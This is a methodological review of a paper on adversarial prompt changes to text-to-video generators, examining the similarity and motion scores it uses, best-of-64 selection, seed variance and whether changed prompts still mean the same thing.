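Here X is the original prompt, X′ is the changed one, and G(X′) is the video the generator makes from X′. The score f measures how well that video does, g measures how similar the two prompts are, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. Without this limit, the test could succeed trivially with a prompt for a completely different video.

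For f, they use ViCLIP, the video-text model that embeds several frames together:

f = cos( text encoder(X), video encoder(G(X′)) )

The model generates the video from the changed prompt, but the score measures how well the video matches the original prompt, because the test checks whether the user still gets what that prompt described.

### Falls of 21 to 30 points

Li and colleagues tested four generators, all released before 2025, on 105 prompts. Of their two main methods, one replaces up to three words with near-synonyms and the other adds a single word. They compared both with QueryFreeAdv, an attack on image generators that they adapted to video. It adds five characters that shift the prompt's text embedding and chooses them without generating any videos.

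| Generator | Original score | Fall with synonyms | Fall with an added word | Fall with QueryFreeAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 3.3 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 0.8 |

According to an appendix, the scores are cosines on VBench's scale, which converts 0.364 to 100, so they are not percentages of fidelity. ModelScope's 81.1 is therefore a cosine of 0.295, which the added word lowered to 0.204. Across the two main columns, the cosine fell by 0.08 to 0.11. These are large drops for this score, since the best and worst of the four generators differ by only 0.03, or 8 points, on ordinary VBench prompts.

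Li and colleagues also describe Open-Sora's fall of 30.1 points as a drop of 37.6%. This treats a cosine of zero as a complete mismatch, but an unrelated video may well score above zero. If unrelated videos had a cosine of 0.10, or 27 points, Open-Sora's score would have fallen 57% of the way to that level. Scoring the original videos against each other's prompts would show how high unrelated videos actually score.

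The falls in score are a poor guide to which generator is most robust. By default, the synonym search stops once the score falls to 50. On ModelScope, stopping at 70 reduced the average fall from 24.4 to 17.4 points, and stopping at 30 increased it to 29.4. With synonyms, HunyuanVideo's score fell by almost as much as ModelScope's, although Li and colleagues call HunyuanVideo notably more robust than the others. It did better with added words, mainly in the tests of motion, and they credit this to a component that rewrites the prompt before generation.

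### Moving the prompt's embedding

QueryFreeAdv moved the prompt's embedding, as it was designed to, but failed to lower the video-text similarity score much. On ModelScope, its three versions moved the embedding by an average of 0.14 to 0.26 in cosine distance, and the added word moved it by 0.21. Yet the score fell by only 2.3 to 3.3 points with QueryFreeAdv, compared with 25.1 for the added word. Prompts whose embeddings moved further didn't lose more either, as Spearman's rho between the shift in the embedding and the fall in similarity was 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three versions.

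A likely reason is that distance doesn't measure the direction of a shift in the text embedding. One shift may have no effect on the generated video, while another of the same length turns the subject into something else. A test of video generators therefore has to evaluate the generated videos, and an attack that only shifts the text embedding may make a generator seem more robust than it is.

The evidence for this is limited. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations only for ModelScope. With 105 prompts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so a weak relationship is still possible. QueryFreeAdv also lowered the scores so little that there was hardly any change to predict. Comparing it with the added word isn't quite fair either, because the added word was the one with the lowest video score out of many candidates. A better test would correlate embedding shifts with scores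 across all those candidates.

In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) found a similar result without an attack. They compared prompts for unusual combinations, such as a snowy beach with waves, with more ordinary versions, such as a tropical beach with waves. On two of three generators, the distance between the two prompts in the text encoder was no better than guessing at predicting which unusual prompts would fail. A measure of how much the generator's own predictions change between the two prompts worked better, but it improved the forecasts only slightly.

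### A separate measure for motion

A frozen clip of a cyclist can still match "a cyclist racing through a city" quite well, and video-text models are bad at checking what moves and in which direction. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that tries to remove motion from the video. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next:

f = flow(frame 1, frame 2) + flow(frame 2, frame 3) + … + flow(frame T−1, frame T)

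On 52 prompts about movement, adding a word lowered the motion score from 45.2 to 3.4 for ModelScope, from 67.9 to 5.5 for Open-Sora, and from 72.1 to 42.2 for HunyuanVideo. QueryFreeAdv again had little effect, and it slightly increased the motion on Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo.

This score also has a loophole. Li and colleagues report that some low-scoring videos from CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo still contained motion, but the moving objects had become smaller or the background moved less. Suppose a cyclist covers 20% of the picture and moves 8 pixels per frame, while everything else stands still. The average movement is 1.6 pixels. At half the height and width, the cyclist covers 5% of the picture and the same ride moves them 4 pixels per frame, so the average falls by seven eighths, to 0.2 pixels. Measuring movement relative to the size of the object would close this loophole, and a person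 or a vision-language judge could check whether the requested action takes place.

Optical flow also doesn't depend on the prompt, so the test can succeed by changing what the video shows. On ModelScope, the videos from the changed prompts had an average similarity of 67 out of 100 to the original videos. Li and colleagues then changed the objective to also favour videos similar to a frozen copy of the original. Similarity to the original videos themselves rose to as much as 86, while the motion score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8. By this measure, a video can lose most of its motion without much change in content.

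Motion scores are also hard to compare between generators because their clips differed in length. In the main test, ModelScope and CogVideoX made 16 frames per clip, and the other two generators made 49. HunyuanVideo scored 35 for clips of 17 frames and 72 for clips of 49 frames.

### The lowest of 64 videos

The method that adds a word generated 64 videos for each prompt, each with a different added word, and Li and colleagues report the lowest score. ModelScope's scores fell less with fewer videos.

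| Videos per prompt | Average fall in score | Expected fall from chance alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.9 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 16.7 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 20.3 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 25.1 | 2.34 |

The last column shows how far the lowest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies below the average. This matters because the same prompt gives a different video when the seed, the number that sets the starting noise, changes. Kang and Zwicker found that generating again with a new seed on the video model Mochi fixed 25% of failures on prompts that exclude something, such as a highway with no vehicles.

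If changing only the seed gave ModelScope's scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 64 videos from an unchanged prompt would score about 12 points below average, almost half of the reported fall. The standard deviation would have to be nearly 11 points to explain the whole fall.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If normally distributed noise were the only cause, going from 8 videos to 64 should make the fall about 1.65 times as large, but it more than doubled. This suggests that a few of the added words lead to very low scores. ModelScope could also produce this pattern by occasionally leaving out the main subject, whatever the wording.

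A typical added word seems to do much less harm than the chosen one. In a separate test, Li and colleagues replaced the first word of each prompt, usually "a" or "an", with a random word. This also adds an unrelated word and removes almost nothing, but ModelScope's score fell by only 4 points. They apparently tried one replacement per prompt in this test, since replacing the most important word did no more damage than deleting it. Most of the 25 points therefore seem to come from choosing among 64 videos.

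*T2VAttack* does not mention fixed seeds in its main text or appendices. Using the same seed before and after the prompt change would help, but one seed isn't enough, because the same noise can develop differently under a new prompt. *T2VAttack* could have followed the design of *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026), which generated videos from 100 prompts with five seeds each, with and without a change to the starting noise, and compared the averages prompt by prompt. An adversarial test should make this comparison with seeds that were not used in the search. Generating 64 videos from the unchanged prompt and keeping the lowest score would also show how much selection alone can lower the score.

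Generating five videos with fresh seeds for every original and every changed prompt would add only 1,050 videos per generator to the 6,720 the search needs, an increase of 16%.

### Prompts that start high

Li and colleagues chose prompts on which all four generators scored well. They took prompts from VBench and 200 new ones from the language model GPT-4o, ranked them separately for each generator, and kept those that ranked high for all four. The generators averaged 80 to 83 on these prompts, compared with 66 to 74 on VBench's own. This choice makes sense because damage is hard to see in a video that is already wrong.

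Some of the chosen prompts may have scored well by luck, so new videos would tend to score lower even without an attack. But this effect seems small. When Li and colleagues regenerated HunyuanVideo's clips with twice as many denoising steps, or at a higher resolution, the average score stayed within half a point of 83. On ModelScope, the fall of about 3 points under QueryFreeAdv includes any effect of luck, so luck can hardly explain a fall of 25 points.

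The more serious limitation is that the results cover only prompts the generators already handled well. These prompts start with high similarity scores, which have more room to fall, so the results don't show how much the score would drop for an ordinary prompt. Running the same test on a random sample of prompts would measure that.

### One score for the search and the verdict

The search uses ViCLIP's score both to select videos and to test whether it succeeded. It therefore favours videos whose scores are too low for their fidelity, as well as videos with low fidelity, so the score can fall further than fidelity does. This is reward hacking in reverse. If score and fidelity have a correlation of 0.3 among the candidate videos, the lowest-scoring of 64 is 2.3 standard deviations below average in score but only 0.7 below average in fidelity.

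In *VARI*, Zhu, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a method for training generators to respond the same way to different wordings of one request. To measure how often low or unstable scores point to real failures, they scored each video against five equivalent wordings, using a mix of VQAScore and VideoScore. People confirmed a fault in 58 out of 100 videos flagged only because their scores varied a lot between wordings, and in 91 out of 100 when a vision-language judge had also found a violated requirement. The judge saw the frames and one requirement at a time, but never the wording of the prompt, so the wording couldn't influence it.

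The 58 doesn't apply directly to *T2VAttack*, which uses a different score and looks for low values instead of variable ones. A fall of 0.08 to 0.11 in cosine is also more likely to be real than a fall of 0.02. The published examples include videos in which the main subject is missing, the kind of error similarity scores detect best. But Li and colleagues picked these examples for illustration, and they report no human ratings or second judge.

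Both checks would be easy to add at the end, because they only need to cover the final pair of videos for each prompt. To check their own method, Zhu and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another company and got similar results (90 out of 100 confirmed). They also had three people compare sets of videos from 200 requests without knowing which training method had produced them. In an adversarial test, raters would see the original prompt and the two videos in random order, and choose the video that better matches the prompt.

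### When the new prompt asks for something else

A lower score counts against the generator only if the original and altered prompts describe the same video. Li and colleagues check this with the cosine similarity between the prompts' sentence embeddings, which averaged 0.81 to 0.84 for synonyms and about 0.90 for an added word. Values this high don't guarantee that the prompts describe the same video. In the same paper, deleting the most important word from a prompt left the similarity at 0.89, and replacing that word with a random one left it at 0.82.

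The added words that lowered the score most were disproportionately nouns. Someone who adds the name of an object to a prompt may well want to see that object, and a generator that includes it is following instructions. ViCLIP compares the video only with the original prompt, so this counts as a failure. Synonyms are safer, but a dictionary synonym can belong to a different sense of the word. Li and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the subject of a prompt with another might not count as a successful attack.

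People could read each pair of prompts and discard those that ask for different things. Zhu and colleagues combined this with an automatic check, in which a language model compares each rewrite with the original on details such as objects, numbers, actions and the order of events, and rejects it if anything was added, lost or changed. A rewrite that adds a noun would usually fail this check. The check rejected about a third of the usable rewrites, even though another language model had written them with instructions to preserve the meaning. People then checked 100 groups of wordings and confirmed that all the wordings matched in 97 of them.

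Generators remain sensitive to wording even with these precautions. Zhu and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo-1.5, a newer model than any in *T2VAttack*, on five equivalent wordings of each request. The gap between the best and worst wording averaged 4.9 points on tests from T2V-CompBench, a benchmark of complex prompts, and 11.7 points on VBench's prompt-related tests. For about 11% of the requests, the video passed with one wording and failed with another. Some of the gap must be due to chance, since the best and worst of five videos always differ somewhat. Still, these results are better evidence of a real weakness than a larger drop in ViCLIP score without a check that the wordings mean the same thing.

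A small fall can also be misleading, because a generator that ignores half of every prompt will hardly react to an added word and so will look robust. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the average and worst scores alongside the gaps, and test whether the generator still responds to changes that alter the meaning. After their training, the gaps shrank to 2.8 and 5.8 points, while the response to changes in meaning grew from 11.4 to 13.9.

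Attacks on safety filters also use similarity scores to check that a video that gets past the filter still shows what the attacker requested. These scores don't measure harm, because a harmless video that matches its prompt can score as high as a harmful one.
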